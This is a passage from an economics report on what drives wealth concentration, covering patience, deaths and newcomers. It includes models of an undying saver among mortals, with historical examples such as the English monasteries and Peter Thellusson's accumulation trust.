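Other models need much smaller differences in patience. *The distribution of wealth and the marginal propensity to consume* (Carroll, Slacalek and colleagues, 2017) combines differing discount rates with a constant death rate and realistic changes in income. In its model, modest differences in preferences or beliefs are enough to match measures of US wealth inequality. The constant death rate probably helps, since it lets a few patient savers accumulate wealth for much longer than a real working life.

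A model can also produce most of the observed concentration of wealth without differences in patience. In Sargent, Wang and Yang's model (*Stochastic Earnings Growth and Equilibrium Wealth Distributions*, 2021), everyone has the same discount rate and starts with the same pay and no wealth. Good or bad luck in their careers then raises or lowers their pay, and each change is permanent. People whose pay has risen a lot save heavily, because their wealth is still small compared with the earnings they could lose.

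Sargent and colleagues also made extreme ages rarer than in the perpetual-youth model by having people pass through several stages of life before they can die. When adult life averages 60 years, 13.5 per cent of people live for more than 120 years after starting work if there is one stage, but only 0.3 per cent do if there are 12.

In this model, new arrivals increase inequality. They have no wealth and a strong reason to save, and the interest rate settles above everyone's discount rate, which helps large fortunes grow. So newcomers can prevent one group from owning everything and still leave a very unequal economy. Because luck in careers can produce much the same distribution, a good match with wealth data is weak evidence that patience explains it.

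### The patience of 3,600 Danes

*Time Discounting, Savings Behavior and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by measuring patience separately from wealth. The researchers had about 3,600 middle-aged Danes choose between sums of money paid at different dates, with real money at stake. They looked up the participants' wealth from 2001 to 2015 in government records, which rely on reports from banks and employers rather than from the participants themselves.

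Among people of the same age, the most patient third ranked on average six to seven percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient third. The gap between the most and least educated thirds was seven percentiles. The gap between people whose parents were in the richest third and those whose parents were in the poorest third was 15 percentiles.

A link between patience and wealth doesn't show that patient people got richer by saving, so the team tested several other explanations:

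- Patient people might simply earn more or come from richer families. After the team allowed for income, education, school grades, attitudes to risk, starting wealth and parents' wealth, at least 80 per cent of the link remained.
- The choices might reflect interest rates. Someone with expensive debts has a good reason to take money early, however patient they are. The team worked out each person's borrowing rate from their accounts, and patience still predicted wealth.
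- People might choose the earlier payment because they are temporarily short of money. But the least patient were more likely to be short of cash in every one of the 15 years, which a temporary setback would not explain.
- Wealth might make people patient. In a second group of 2,550 Danes, a survey had measured patience at the age of 18 to 21, about 30 years before the wealth records. It also predicted who would be richer.

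The link between patience and wealth disappeared among people whose cash and other liquid assets were worth less than a month's income. They can't borrow much more, so greater impatience can't make them much poorer. Among everyone else, people with the highest measured patience ranked 12 percentiles higher in wealth than those with the lowest.

These results support the basic theory, but the effect looks modest compared with the prediction that the most patient will own everything. This may be partly because experiments measure patience imperfectly from a few choices, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. Wealth ranks can also hide large differences in wealth near the top. Epper and colleagues found that patient people were more likely to be in the richest tenth, but a representative sample of 3,600 includes only about 36 people from the richest 1 per cent.

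### Leaving the rich list

The best source on the very richest Americans is *Forbes* magazine's yearly list of the 400 largest fortunes. *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (Gomez, 2016) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of the households on the 1983 list were still there in 2017. Zheng (2021) reports that newly wealthy households replace about a tenth of the list each year. Only 20 per cent of the people on the 1982 list had family on the 2018 list.

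Most of this turnover happens for reasons other than death. The *Supplement to "Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares"* (Gomez, 2023) tracks the richest US households, defined as a fixed fraction of all households that equals 400 in 2017. Between 2010 and 2017, about 1.6 per cent of them died each year, while 5.9 per cent dropped out of the group alive. A household can drop out without losing its fortune if its wealth grows more slowly than that of its rivals.

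Death rates are probably similar among rich people elsewhere. *Who is in equilibrium?* (2024) estimates that an average of 2 per cent of Italian billionaires die each year. The estimate applies national death rates to the billionaires' ages, so it may be slightly high for people who can afford the best care. But deaths take time to affect a new class of rich people. Gomez found no deaths among the 50 or so richest people in Russia between 2010 and 2017.

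The order of the richest people on *Forbes*-style lists also changes quickly. *Wealth rheology* (2021) compared the world's 100 richest people in 2000 with those in later years and found that the correlation between their ranks fell to zero in roughly 20 years. Some of that fall comes from the method, which gives random ranks to people missing from a list. Even so, 20 years is much less than the 50 or so that a death rate of 2 per cent would suggest.

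### How much deaths take from the top each year

Turnover alone doesn't show whether the top group as a whole is gaining or losing. *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez, 2023) splits the growth of the group's wealth share into three parts. The first is how fast the fortunes already in the group grow compared with the economy. The second comes from people overtaking each other. When someone just outside the group has a very good year and someone inside it has a bad one, they swap places, so the group always keeps the richer of the two. This raises the group's share even if the average fortune grows no faster than the economy. The third part, demography, comes from deaths, heirs and population growth.

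In *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, Blanchet (2022) made a similar calculation for the richest 1 per cent of Americans. Tax data don't follow the same people for long enough to show who overtakes whom, so Blanchet inferred these movements from changes in the shape of the wealth distribution.

The table compares the results, in percentage points a year. The first two rows explain growth in the top group's share of wealth, and the third explains growth in its average wealth after inflation.

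| Study and group | Total growth | Existing fortunes | People overtaking each other | Demography and inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez, *Forbes* list, 1983–2017 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| Gomez, *Forbes* list, 2010–2017 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Blanchet, richest 1%, 1979–2019 | 4.2 | −4.1 | 9.0 | −0.7 |

The gap between −0.3 and −1.4 comes mostly from different definitions. The earlier version compares fortunes with the country's total wealth, so it counts most of the effect of population growth under existing fortunes. The later version compares them with wealth per person and counts population growth under demography. The number of US households grew by about 1.2 per cent a year between 1983 and 2017, so the −0.3 would be about −1.5 under the later definition.

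In the 2010s, deaths alone reduced the group's share by 0.9 points a year, heirs and other new households at the top added back 0.3, and population growth reduced it by 0.8. Population growth matters because a fixed fraction of a larger population includes more people, and the extra members are poorer than the rest of the group.

On its own, a loss of 1.4 per cent a year would halve the group's share in about 50 years. In the 2010s it was also enough to cancel the whole gain from people overtaking each other. By Gomez's earlier estimate, that gain had shrunk from 3.2 per cent a year in the 1980s to 1.5 per cent in the 2010s, partly because fortunes had become less volatile and partly because the richest had moved so far ahead that they were harder to overtake.

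Over longer periods, returns, saving and luck matter more than demography. In Blanchet's figures for 1979 to 2019, demography subtracted 1.8 points a year, inheritance added 1.1, and people overtaking each other added 9. In Blanchet's simulation, a 100 per cent tax on the part of every estate above $100,000 eventually lowered the top 1 per cent's share by only 1.5 points, from about 37 or 38 per cent. Even if the rich lost nearly everything at death, this would happen only once a generation, and other people would keep getting rich in the meantime.

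The largest real fortunes also grow much faster than patience alone makes fortunes grow in the perpetual-youth model. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy* traced people's wealth back over 26 years. The richest 0.1 per cent of those aged 50 to 54 owned 124 times the average, up from about 7 times in their mid-20s, so their wealth grew about 18-fold relative to the average. Over the same period, a three-point gap in discount rates raises a patient person's consumption relative to an impatient person's by a factor of only about 2.2. Selecting people who ended up rich exaggerates how quickly a typical rich person's wealth grows, but most of these fortunes must owe more to returns, earnings or luck than to patience. These people also started out with some wealth, while newcomers in the models start with only their wages.

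### What would happen without deaths

Gomez gives a formula for demography's effect on the top share, which can help to estimate what longer lives would do. Let n be population growth, p the death rate, k the fraction of a fortune that an heir receives and ζ (zeta) the Pareto exponent. Compared with wealth per person, demography then changes the top share each year by

−n/ζ − p × (1 − k^ζ)/ζ.

With population growth of 1 per cent, a death rate of 1.5 per cent, an exponent of 1.5 and heirs who receive 60 per cent, this comes to −1.2 per cent a year, close to the figure for the 2010s. If heirs receive nothing, the formula reduces to −(n + p)/ζ. Since n + p is the birth rate, b, only new arrivals matter in that case, as they did for the ceiling on the interest rate.

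In a steady state, the effects of existing fortunes, overtaking and demography on the top share add up to zero. Gomez estimates that a fortune's yearly growth typically varies by about 27 percentage points around the average. With a Pareto exponent of 1.5, the top share is stable if existing fortunes grow 0.6 per cent a year more slowly than wealth per person. The table keeps that figure fixed and changes births and deaths. For simplicity, it assumes that wealth follows a Pareto distribution at every level.

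| Death rate | Birth rate | Inheritance | Pareto exponent | Share of the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.5% | Heirs receive 60% | 1.50 | 22% |
| 1.5% | 2.5% | Heirs receive nothing | 1.60 | 18% |
| 0% | 2.5% | None | 1.60 | 18% |
| 0% | 1% | None | 1.37 | 29% |
| 0% | 0% | None | 1.17 | 51% |

Ending death makes no difference here if the same number of newcomers keep arriving and heirs would have received nothing anyway. If population growth stays at 1 per cent, ending death means fewer newcomers, and the top share rises from 22 to 29 per cent. Without any newcomers, it rises to 51 per cent. The table leaves out the changes that longer lives would cause in saving and the interest rate.

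The result depends heavily on how fast existing fortunes grow, which is what the studies disagree about most. If heirs receive nothing, the top share can stabilise only if these fortunes outgrow wealth per person by less than b, which is the earlier bound on r in another form. On the *Forbes* list in the 2010s, they outgrew it by 3.1 per cent a year. Deaths and population growth came to only about 2.6 per cent, so at that pace the top share would have kept rising even without inheritance. Blanchet, however, estimates that existing fortunes shrink on average because the rich spend so much, and that the share of the top 1 per cent is levelling off. The 400 richest may save more of their income than the rest of the top 1 per cent, but the *Forbes* figures also reflect seven good years on the stock market.

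## One undying saver among people who die

Suppose one owner of capital is an undying agent, meaning that it does not age and has no natural end of life, while everyone else earns a wage, retires and dies. The undying agent could be a person, an institution or an AI system. In the simplest case, it starts with some capital, earns no wage, and keeps the same discount rate, ρ, forever.

In Becker's model, where no one dies, the most patient saver ends up with all the capital. When a very patient saver who never dies lives among people who do, that saver may end up with most of the capital, a modest share or almost none, depending mainly on how much the others save for old age.

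### When its share grows

With logarithmic utility, the undying agent spends a fraction ρ of its wealth each year and earns r on it, so its wealth grows at r − ρ. Its share of all wealth rises only if that is faster than the economy grows. A small newcomer hardly affects the interest rate, so what counts at first is the rate that mortals' own saving would produce. The entry test is therefore

interest rate with mortals alone > ρ + growth rate of the economy.

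With a discount rate of 1 per cent and economic growth of 2 per cent, the hurdle is 3 per cent. If the interest rate would be 5 per cent with only mortals saving, the undying agent's wealth at first grows by 4 per cent a year, fast enough to double its share of total wealth in about 35 years. Its saving adds to the capital stock, which lowers the interest rate. Once the rate has fallen to 3 per cent, the agent's wealth grows only as fast as the economy, so its share stops rising and it holds whatever capital the mortals don't.

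If the interest rate would be 2.5 per cent with only mortals in the economy, the undying agent's wealth still grows by 1.5 per cent a year, but its share of total wealth shrinks towards zero. The interest rate it needs to maintain its share is higher if extra consumption loses its value faster. At σ = 2, that rate is ρ plus twice the growth rate, or 5 per cent in this example.

Laitner (2001), in *Secular Changes in Wealth Inequality and Inheritance*, proved that a version of this test holds for family lines that save for their descendants. In the long run, either the interest rate equals the hurdle and these families leave inheritances, or the rate is below the hurdle and they leave nothing.

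Population growth raises the hurdle for a single undying agent, because the agent doesn't multiply. In the perpetual-youth example with two types, suppose the undying agent has the same 1 per cent discount rate as the patient half. If births and deaths are both 2 per cent a year, the interest rate with mortals alone is 2 per cent and the hurdle is 1 per cent, so the agent clears it. If deaths fall to 1 per cent while births stay at 2 per cent, the population grows by 1 per cent a year. The hurdle then rises to 2 per cent and the interest rate is about 1.94 per cent, so the agent narrowly fails to clear it.

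### What mortals keep

The two-period model with logarithmic utility gives a simple formula for mortals' share of the capital. Each period lasts about 30 years. Let Y be output over a period and α the capital share, the fraction of output that goes to the owners of capital, so wages are (1 − α)Y. (In the perpetual-youth model, α was the rate at which wages fall with age.) Suppose capital wears out completely within a period, so its owners get back only αY.

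Young mortals save a fraction s of their wages, and old mortals spend all they have, so mortals' capital in the next period is s(1 − α)Y.

The undying agent gives the next period a weight β relative to this one. With logarithmic utility it saves a fraction β of its wealth each period and spends the rest. If R is the return over the period, its wealth grows by a factor of β(1 + R). In a steady state this must equal the economy's own growth factor, G, so

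1 + R = G/β.

Next period's output is GY, and its capital owners receive αGY. Dividing this by 1 + R gives the capital that must be in place, which is αβY. The growth factor has cancelled out. Mortals own s(1 − α)Y of this capital, so their share is

s(1 − α)/(αβ).

The denominator, αβY, is what the undying agent would save if it owned all the capital. If mortals save less than that, the undying agent can own some of the capital. If they save more, the formula gives a number above 1, which means the undying agent fails the entry test and mortals end up with all the capital.

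In the table, the undying agent discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, so β is about 0.74. The two saving rates come from the earlier Diamond example, where the impatient half of the population discounts at 4 per cent and the patient half at 1 per cent.

| Capital share | Mortals' share if they save 23% of wages | Mortals' share if they save 43% of wages |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 62% | 100% |
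| One half | 31% | 58% |
| Four fifths | 8% | 15% |

In the top right cell, mortals gradually displace the undying agent as owners of capital, even though it is exactly as patient as they are. They save more because they will have no wage in old age, whereas the undying agent saves only for the return. If it started with all the capital, it would own less than half after one generation and about 4 per cent after 300 years.

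When the undying agent passes the test, the capital share also determines how quickly its holdings grow. Suppose mortals save 23 per cent of their wages and the undying agent starts with a thousandth of the capital. The agent takes roughly 370 years to reach half its final share of the capital if the capital share is one third, 170 years if it is one half and 80 years if it is four fifths.

### Why wages protect mortals

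Mortals in this model buy capital with their wages, and each new generation earns wages that the undying agent doesn't own. The young save the same fraction of their wages however rich the undying agent becomes.

Even if the undying owner never spent anything, giving it a β of 1, mortals who save 23 per cent of their wages would still hold 46 per cent of the capital when the capital share is one third. Halving wages relative to output would harm them more than any increase in the owner's patience.

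The undying agent's saving also raises wages. If capital's share of income is one third, mortals save 23 per cent of their wages and there is no growth, the total capital stock roughly doubles in the long run and wages rise by about 27 per cent. Mortals therefore own 27 per cent more capital than before, although their share of the total has fallen from 100 to 62 per cent. But the interest rate on their savings falls from about 2.6 to 1 per cent a year, so they consume 27 per cent more when young and 21 per cent less when old. By their own preferences, they are better off on balance.

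Mortals build up capital from their wages only if they have a reason to save, and in the perpetual-youth model with constant wages, nobody retires. If an undying agent with a discount rate of 1 per cent enters the two-type example with a constant population, r falls to 1 per cent and even the patient mortals stop saving. The undying agent ends up with the whole capital stock if no one can borrow against future pay. If people can borrow, it also lends to the impatient, who end up owing 20 years' pay on average. They still keep 40 per cent of the value of their future wages, because new people keep arriving without debts.

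Longer retirements therefore raise mortals' share of capital, as long as people save for them. If the saving rate in the two-period example rises from 23 to 30 per cent, mortals' share rises from 62 to 81 per cent. Total capital, wages and the interest rate do not change in the long run, because the undying agent holds that much less.

Laitner suggested that this may help explain why wealth became more equal in the United States and Britain during much of the twentieth century. As people lived longer, they saved more for retirement, which reduced the importance of inherited fortunes without changing the interest rate. By the same reasoning, state pensions paid out of current taxes give workers less reason to save and raise the dynastic families' share of wealth. Kurose (2020), in *A Two-class Economy from the Multi-sectoral Perspective*, reports that Michl and Foley reached a similar result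 in 2004 and found that a pension reserve fund reduces this effect.

### An owner large enough to move the interest rate

The formula assumes that the undying agent takes r as given. That is reasonable while it owns a thousandth of the capital, but much less so once it owns 38 per cent. As in Sorger's objection to Becker's theorem, a large owner has a reason to save less, because its own saving lowers r.

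In the two-period example, extra capital also raises wages, which leads mortals to save more and lowers the return again in the next generation. If one third of income goes to capital and mortals save 23 per cent of their wages, an undying agent that took both effects into account would stop once it owned about 23 per cent of the capital, instead of 38 per cent. The interest rate would settle at about 1.7 per cent a year rather than 1 per cent.

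This restraint matters much less when wages are a small part of income. With a capital share of four fifths, the same calculation gives the undying agent 90 per cent, compared with 92 per cent if it ignores its own size. The restraint would disappear if many undying agents competed, since each would own too little to affect r.

### Pasinetti against Samuelson and Modigliani

Economists argued over a very similar model in the 1960s. *Rate of Profit and Income Distribution* (Pasinetti, 1962) divided society into workers, who receive wages and some profits, and capitalists, who live on profits alone. Each class saves a fixed fraction of its income, and capitalists save the larger fraction. The paper corrected an earlier model by Nicholas Kaldor, which overlooked that workers who save must own some capital and receive part of the profits.

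Capitalists' wealth grows at their saving rate times r. In a steady state it must grow as fast as the economy, so

r = growth rate/capitalists' saving rate.

If the economy grows by 3 per cent a year and capitalists save half their profits, the return on capital, r, is 6 per cent, regardless of workers' saving or firms' technology. The same rule applies to the undying agent. When r equals the agent's discount rate, ρ, plus the growth rate, the agent saves just enough of its income for its wealth to grow as fast as the economy.

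In *The Pasinetti Paradox in Neoclassical and More General Models* (1966), Samuelson and Modigliani argued that this holds only if workers' saving rate is below capitalists' saving rate times the capital share. Otherwise workers accumulate capital faster than capitalists, whose share of it falls towards zero. James Meade had made a similar point in 1963.

The condition has the same form as the entry test in the two-period model. Both compare what workers save with what the other class would save if it received all capital income.

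Samuelson and Modigliani illustrated their condition with a capital share of 25 per cent and a capitalist saving rate of 20 per cent. At these values, capitalists survive only if workers save less than 5 per cent of their income. According to Lima (2003), in *Whose saving behavior really matters in the long run?*, Pasinetti replied that more realistic figures put the threshold at 12 to 16 per cent. So the two sides disagreed partly about numbers, and whether an undying agent survives depends on numbers of this kind.

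They also disagreed about technology. Workers' saving can displace the capitalists only if firms can use all the capital that workers want to own. Samuelson and Modigliani assumed that capital per unit of output can adjust smoothly to any level of saving. Joan Robinson compared this to "putting the rabbit into the hat in full view of the audience". Pasinetti's equation does not depend on this assumption, but it applies only while workers save less than the economy invests.

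Kurose supports Pasinetti on this point, using a model with many kinds of capital goods and workers who live for two periods. The steady state depends on technology if capitalists disappear, but not if they survive. The 62 per cent and 100 per cent in the table above both rely on a particular technology, and the 100 per cent also requires firms to find a use for whatever mortals save.

Kaldor thought high saving was a feature of business income, because companies have to keep part of their profits to survive, whoever owns their shares. He therefore rejected Samuelson and Modigliani's view that a theory like Pasinetti's needed a hereditary class of big savers.

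### Would the undying agent survive in practice?

Recent models replace Pasinetti's fixed saving rates with people who plan ahead. Workers save for retirement, and capitalists behave as if they live forever. Stiglitz (2015), in *New Theoretical Perspectives on the Distribution of Income and Wealth among Individuals*, keeps a fixed saving rate for capitalists but assumes workers live for two periods. If workers save more, they own more of the capital, but total capital and wages stay the same. If they save enough to push r below the level that capitalists need, the capitalists disappear and this result no longer holds. Stiglitz thinks workers normally save less than that.

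*Growth and income distribution in an economy with dynasties and overlapping generations* (Sasaki, 2022) comes to the same conclusion with capitalists who plan over an infinite future. For realistic values of patience, growth and technology, the economy is likely to reach a steady state in which capitalists survive.

Mortals hold a larger share of wealth in the two-period example above than in these models, mainly because all the example's capital wears out within 30 years. When capital lasts longer, the economy holds more of it at any given interest rate, but mortals' savings depend on their wages, so those savings make up a smaller part of the total. The next table shows mortals' share of wealth with a capital share of one third, no growth and the same undying agent.

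| Capital that wears out in 30 years | Mortals save 23% of wages | Mortals save 43% of wages |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 62% | 100% |
| 70% (about 4% a year) | 48% | 90% |
| None | 16% | 30% |

Even the thriftier mortals can drive out the undying agent only if capital depreciates by more than about 5.4 per cent a year. Such models commonly use estimates between 4 and 6 per cent, so this case is close to the borderline. With a capital share of one half, the undying agent survives in every row.

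Growth no longer cancels out when some capital lasts beyond the period. In the middle row, if mortals save 23 per cent, growth of 2 per cent a year raises their share from 48 to about 55 per cent, because each generation's wages are larger relative to the capital it finds. This agrees with Sasaki and Stiglitz, who both find that slower growth normally increases the capitalists' share.

Mattauch, Klenert and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming wealth inequality by capital taxes that finance public investment*, chose numbers for a model of this kind to match American wealth. Their capitalists stand for the richest 5 per cent of the population, who owned 62 per cent of net worth in 2007. They used 30-year periods and a capital share of 38 per cent, and they picked discount rates of 1.5 per cent a year for capitalists and 5.5 per cent for workers so that the model would reproduce the 62 per cent.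 The match therefore doesn't show that the rich behave like people who never die.

They also considered capitalists who earn wages. Workers then own less, because capitalists receive some of the wages that workers would have saved from. According to a figure Kurose mentions, the richest 1 per cent of American households receive about 7 per cent of the country's wages. In the two-period formula, an undying agent that earned 7 per cent of all wages would reduce mortals' share from 62 to 58 per cent.

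### Taxing an owner that never dies

A tax on the income from capital doesn't reduce the after-tax return that the undying agent earns in the long run, because the agent saves less until capital is scarce enough to bring that return back to its old level. With less capital, wages are lower. Stiglitz shows that workers' total income falls even if the government gives them all the tax revenue.

A tax that falls only on the capitalists' wealth works better because it exempts retirement savings. Wages still fall, but workers earn a higher return on what they save. In Stiglitz's model, a moderate tax makes workers better off, while a very high one drives out the capitalists and leaves no revenue to share.

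Mattauch and colleagues instead let the government invest the revenue from a general capital tax in something that makes workers more productive, such as education. The outcome depends on how easily firms can replace labour with capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in capital per worker when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of capital.

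With an elasticity of 1, their formula gives workers 34 per cent of private capital without a tax, 38 per cent with a tax of 21 per cent and about 50 per cent with a tax of 50 per cent. The capitalists disappear at a tax of about 81 per cent. A high enough tax eliminates them whenever the elasticity is above roughly 0.82. At lower elasticities, very high taxes can make capital so scarce that wages shrink to a small part of income and workers end up with a smaller share of capital.

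Economists disagree about whether the elasticity is above or below 0.82. Mattauch and colleagues cite a review in which 26 of 31 studies found an elasticity below 1, and other work arguing for a value above 1. They conclude that taxes of this kind probably reduce inequality, though perhaps only slightly if the elasticity is low.

### Bubbles and very low interest rates

Like the families in Weil's economy, mortals can own so much capital that the interest rate r stays below the growth rate, which makes bubbles possible. Tirole (1985), in *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations*, worked out when such bubbles can last. A bubble has to grow at the interest rate to be worth holding, so if r is permanently above the growth rate, the bubble can't last because it would eventually cost more than everyone's savings.

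According to Grossman and Yanagawa (1993), Tirole showed in 1982 that bubbles are also impossible if a fixed number of people live forever and trade only with each other. Somebody would have to hold the asset at every date, but anyone who planned to hold part of it forever would do better to sell that part and spend the money.

It might seem to follow that a single undying agent would rule out bubbles among mortals too. *Existence and Calculation of Optimal Equilibria on Overlapping Generations Economies* (2025) lists households that live forever among the assumptions economists use to exclude the inefficiency that comes with very low interest rates. But an undying agent that owns only ordinary capital can't do this. There are three cases, depending on the interest rate that mortals would produce alone:

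- If it is below the growth rate, a bubble is possible. The undying agent fails the entry test and its share shrinks towards zero, so it can't prevent the bubble.
- If it is between the growth rate and the growth rate plus ρ, a bubble can't last, and the undying agent still fails the test.
- If it is above the growth rate plus ρ, the undying agent passes. It pushes r down, but only to a level that is still above the growth rate.

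So wherever the undying agent grows important, bubbles were already impossible without it.

The case is different when an undying agent has a permanent income of its own. Suppose the capital share is one quarter, mortals save 43 per cent of their wages, capital wears out completely each period and the economy doesn't grow. With mortals alone, the interest rate r is about −0.85 per cent a year, and a bubble worth up to about 2.2 years' output could last forever.

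If the economy also includes an undying worker who earns a thousandth of its output every year, the present value of those wages is infinite at a negative interest rate. The worker could then borrow and spend without limit and still repay every lender. The economy's output is limited, so the interest rate r has to rise above the growth rate. In the steady state the worker owes about 2.2 years' output, r is about 0.05 per cent, and the interest takes up the worker's whole wage. Mortals hold this debt as retirement savings, where they might otherwise have held a bubble.

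The result depends on the value of future income, not on how long people live. Manuel Santos and Michael Woodford proved a general version in 1997. Hirano, Jinnai and Toda (2022) explain that if the present value of the economy's total income is finite, an asset in positive supply is worth no more than the income it will pay. An undying worker with a fixed share of total income makes that present value finite, provided lenders will accept the worker's future wages as security. If they won't, r can stay below the growth rate.

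Land can have the same effect even if all its owners are mortal. Hirano and Toda (2026), in *Land and Infinite Debt Rollover*, allow any mix of people with finite and infinite lives. They prove that bubbles are impossible if the share of income that goes to landowners never falls towards zero. A piece of land has a finite price, so its future rent must have a finite present value, and any income that stays in proportion to that rent must have one too. If land's share does shrink towards zero, and mortals would otherwise accept a low enough interest rate, the price of land itself includes a bubble.

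Their evidence comes from farmland in Iowa, where rent fell from 7.5 per cent of the land price in 1994 to 2.3 per cent in 2025. They estimate that a bubble accounts for half of the 2025 price. The estimate depends on their assumption that differences between farming districts stayed stable, but it suggests that bubbles may exist in a country that already has many owners without a natural lifespan.

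The undying worker rules out bubbles by having a fixed share of total income. Families in Weil's economy also live forever, but each family's share shrinks as the population grows, so bubbles remain possible.

An undying agent may also fail to make the economy's path predictable. In some overlapping-generations models, several paths are possible, and which one the economy follows depends on what people expect. Stiglitz gives an example in which people who expect a high interest rate save little, which makes capital scarce and the rate high. If they expect a low rate, they save more, and the rate turns out to be low.

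Muller and Woodford (1988), in *Determinacy of equilibrium in stationary economies*, studied this problem in economies with land, production and both mortal and immortal people. They found that many paths can remain possible, and not just for a few special parameter values. They could guarantee a single path only in extreme cases. The two-period example avoids the problem because mortals with logarithmic utility save the same fraction of their wages whatever interest rate they expect.

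## Owners that already outlive people

Churches, universities, charities and companies don't grow old, and some have lasted for many centuries. Yet none has gradually acquired much of an economy's capital, as an undying saver could in theory. Most never saved that way, because their founders wanted them to spend their income. Some lost everything in a single event, such as a seizure by the state. Two famous funds whose founders did order decades of saving grew far more slowly than forecast.

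### How shocks keep wealth shares steady

In this report, a dissipation shock is any event other than death that resets a fortune to a low level. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, use such shocks to explain how individual fortunes can keep growing while the overall distribution of wealth stays the same. Their definition also includes death. Their other examples are an heir who stops caring about later generations and spends everything, a sudden bout of extreme impatience, and an investment that becomes worthless. Births count too, because a newcomer with only a wage is in the same position as a household that has just lost its savings.

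All households in their basic model are equally patient. Without shocks, every fortune would grow at the same rate, and nothing in the model would determine how much each household owned.

Suppose each household has a 4 per cent chance every year of losing all its financial wealth, though it keeps its wage. Well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, and the discount rate, ρ, is 1 per cent. The risk of loss adds to this rate, as the risk of death did in Blanchard's model, so households plan as if they discounted at 5 per cent. If the interest rate, r, is 6 per cent, a household's total wealth grows by 1 per cent in each year without such a loss.

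Suppose that financial wealth makes up a quarter of total wealth and human wealth the rest. Growth of 1 per cent in total wealth then adds 4 per cent to financial wealth, the same amount that the shocks remove. The economy's capital stays constant, although every household that avoids a shock keeps getting richer.

In general, the model reaches a steady state when

growth of surviving fortunes/yearly risk of a shock = net capital share,

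where the net capital share is the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital after depreciation. As in the perpetual-youth model, wealth follows a Pareto distribution. Its exponent is 1 divided by the net capital share, so it is 4 in this example. If capital's share of income rose to a half, the exponent would fall to 2, and there would be many more very large fortunes. Shocks therefore limit the largest fortunes less as wages become a smaller part of income.

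Moll and colleagues set the risk of a shock at 4.5 per cent a year, or about once every 22 years. They chose this figure so that saving would respond to the interest rate by a plausible amount, not by counting lost fortunes. In a fuller version of their model with risky investments, they raised capital's share of income from 34.5 to 42.8 per cent, as happened in the United States between 1980 and 2014. The Pareto exponent for incomes fell from about 1.85 to 1.54, which is roughly three quarters of the measured change.

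An endowment has no wage, so it cannot rebuild after losing everything, as a household can. The model also treats all causes of loss alike. For an owner that never dies, it matters whether an event takes the whole fortune or only slows its growth, and whether it affects one owner or all of them at once.

### Seizure: a third of England's land

The English monasteries became some of the largest owners on record that outlive people. There were 35 on the eve of the Norman Conquest in 1066, and about 600 more opened over the next century. Rich landowners gave them land and expected the monks' prayers in return. According to Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2015), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, the monasteries eventually held about a third of all land. They acquired it mainly through gifts, not by saving, and used the income to support the monks.

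Gifts of land to monasteries cost lords money. When an ordinary landholder died, the lord above them could collect a payment from the heir, or take the land back if there was no heir. The lord could do neither with a monastery's land, because a monastery never died. In 1279 Edward I banned transfers of land into what lawyers called mortmain, or "dead hand". Under the law, as translated in Fordham University's *Statute of Mortmain*, the immediate lord had a year to seize any land transferred illegally. If that lord did nothing, each higher lord had a turn, and finally the king could take it.

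The Crown could still license gifts despite the ban, but new foundations fell sharply after 1300. Heldring and colleagues link this fall to changes in the law. Donors turned to endowing private chapels in churches.

Mortmain laws limited new gifts to monasteries but let them keep what they already had. England and Wales still had 825 religious houses in 1535, when Henry VIII began to seize their property. A monastery founded in 1075 would have been 460 years old by then. The Crown quickly sold the land, and much of it ended up with the gentry, a rising class of commercial farmers.

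Moll and colleagues assume that rich and poor households face the same risk of a shock. That is probably wrong for seizure of property. A ruler gains much more by taking a third of the country's land than by taking one small estate, so the risk may grow with a household's wealth.

### Sixty years of saving that produced nothing

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant banker, came much closer than any monastery to creating the immortal saver that the theory describes. He died in 1797 and left about £600,000 in trust, after providing for his widow and six children. The trustees had to reinvest all the income in land until the last son, grandson or grandson's child who was alive or in the womb at his death had died. There were nine such people. The trustees would then divide the estate among the eldest male descendants of his three sons, so nobody alive when he died could receive any of it.

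In a review of trust law, the Scottish Law Commission reports a forecast from the time that the fund would exceed £19 million if it grew at 5 per cent for 70 years. The last of the nine died in 1856, after nearly 60 years. At 5 per cent, £600,000 would have grown to more than £10 million by then, but in 1859 the estate was worth little more than half a million pounds.

The usual explanation is legal costs. The family went to court nine months after Thellusson's death, and although the will survived, the lawsuits lasted about 60 years, produced more than 950 court orders and cost an estimated £150,000. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, Robert Peel gave a higher figure for a shorter period in an 1833 debate on the estate. He put legal and management costs together at £178,827 since Thellusson's death, or nearly £5,000 a year.

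Those costs were enormous, but they can't explain the whole shortfall. The estate's income in 1797 was nearly £20,000 a year, a return of about 3.3 per cent. A fund that earned 3.3 per cent and paid out £5,000 a year would still have grown to about £1.6 million by 1833. So either the land earned less than that or the trustees spent money on other things. One member of Parliament said in the same debate that the family had directed all the land purchases and that the trustees had considered its convenience each time, which may explain part of the shortfall.

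The trust lasted its full term without a dissipation shock. It failed because its wealth didn't compound, and without compounding, a saver gains nothing from living forever.

### Laws against saving for too long

Before it was clear how the fund would perform, Parliament passed the Accumulations Act of 1800, which restricted how long trustees could add income to capital. Its supporters presented it as a way "to prevent the effects of posthumous avarice". The main options were the founder's lifetime, 21 years after the founder's death, or the childhood of certain beneficiaries. A fund that grew 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's wealth would less than double relative to that wealth in 21 years.

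According to the official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, people feared that unlimited accumulation could compromise the country's economic independence or threaten the power of the Crown. The new law didn't apply to Thellusson's own will.

Thellusson had obeyed an older limit, the rule against perpetuities, which English courts developed in the late seventeenth century. Under this rule, it must be certain from the start that any future owner will acquire a definite right to the property within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift takes effect. A gift in a will to the first of Anna's children to reach 21 is valid, because any child of hers who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of her death. A gift to the first of her children to become a doctor was void under the original rule unless one of them already was a doctor, because the first might not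 qualify until 50, which could be more than 21 years after Anna's death.

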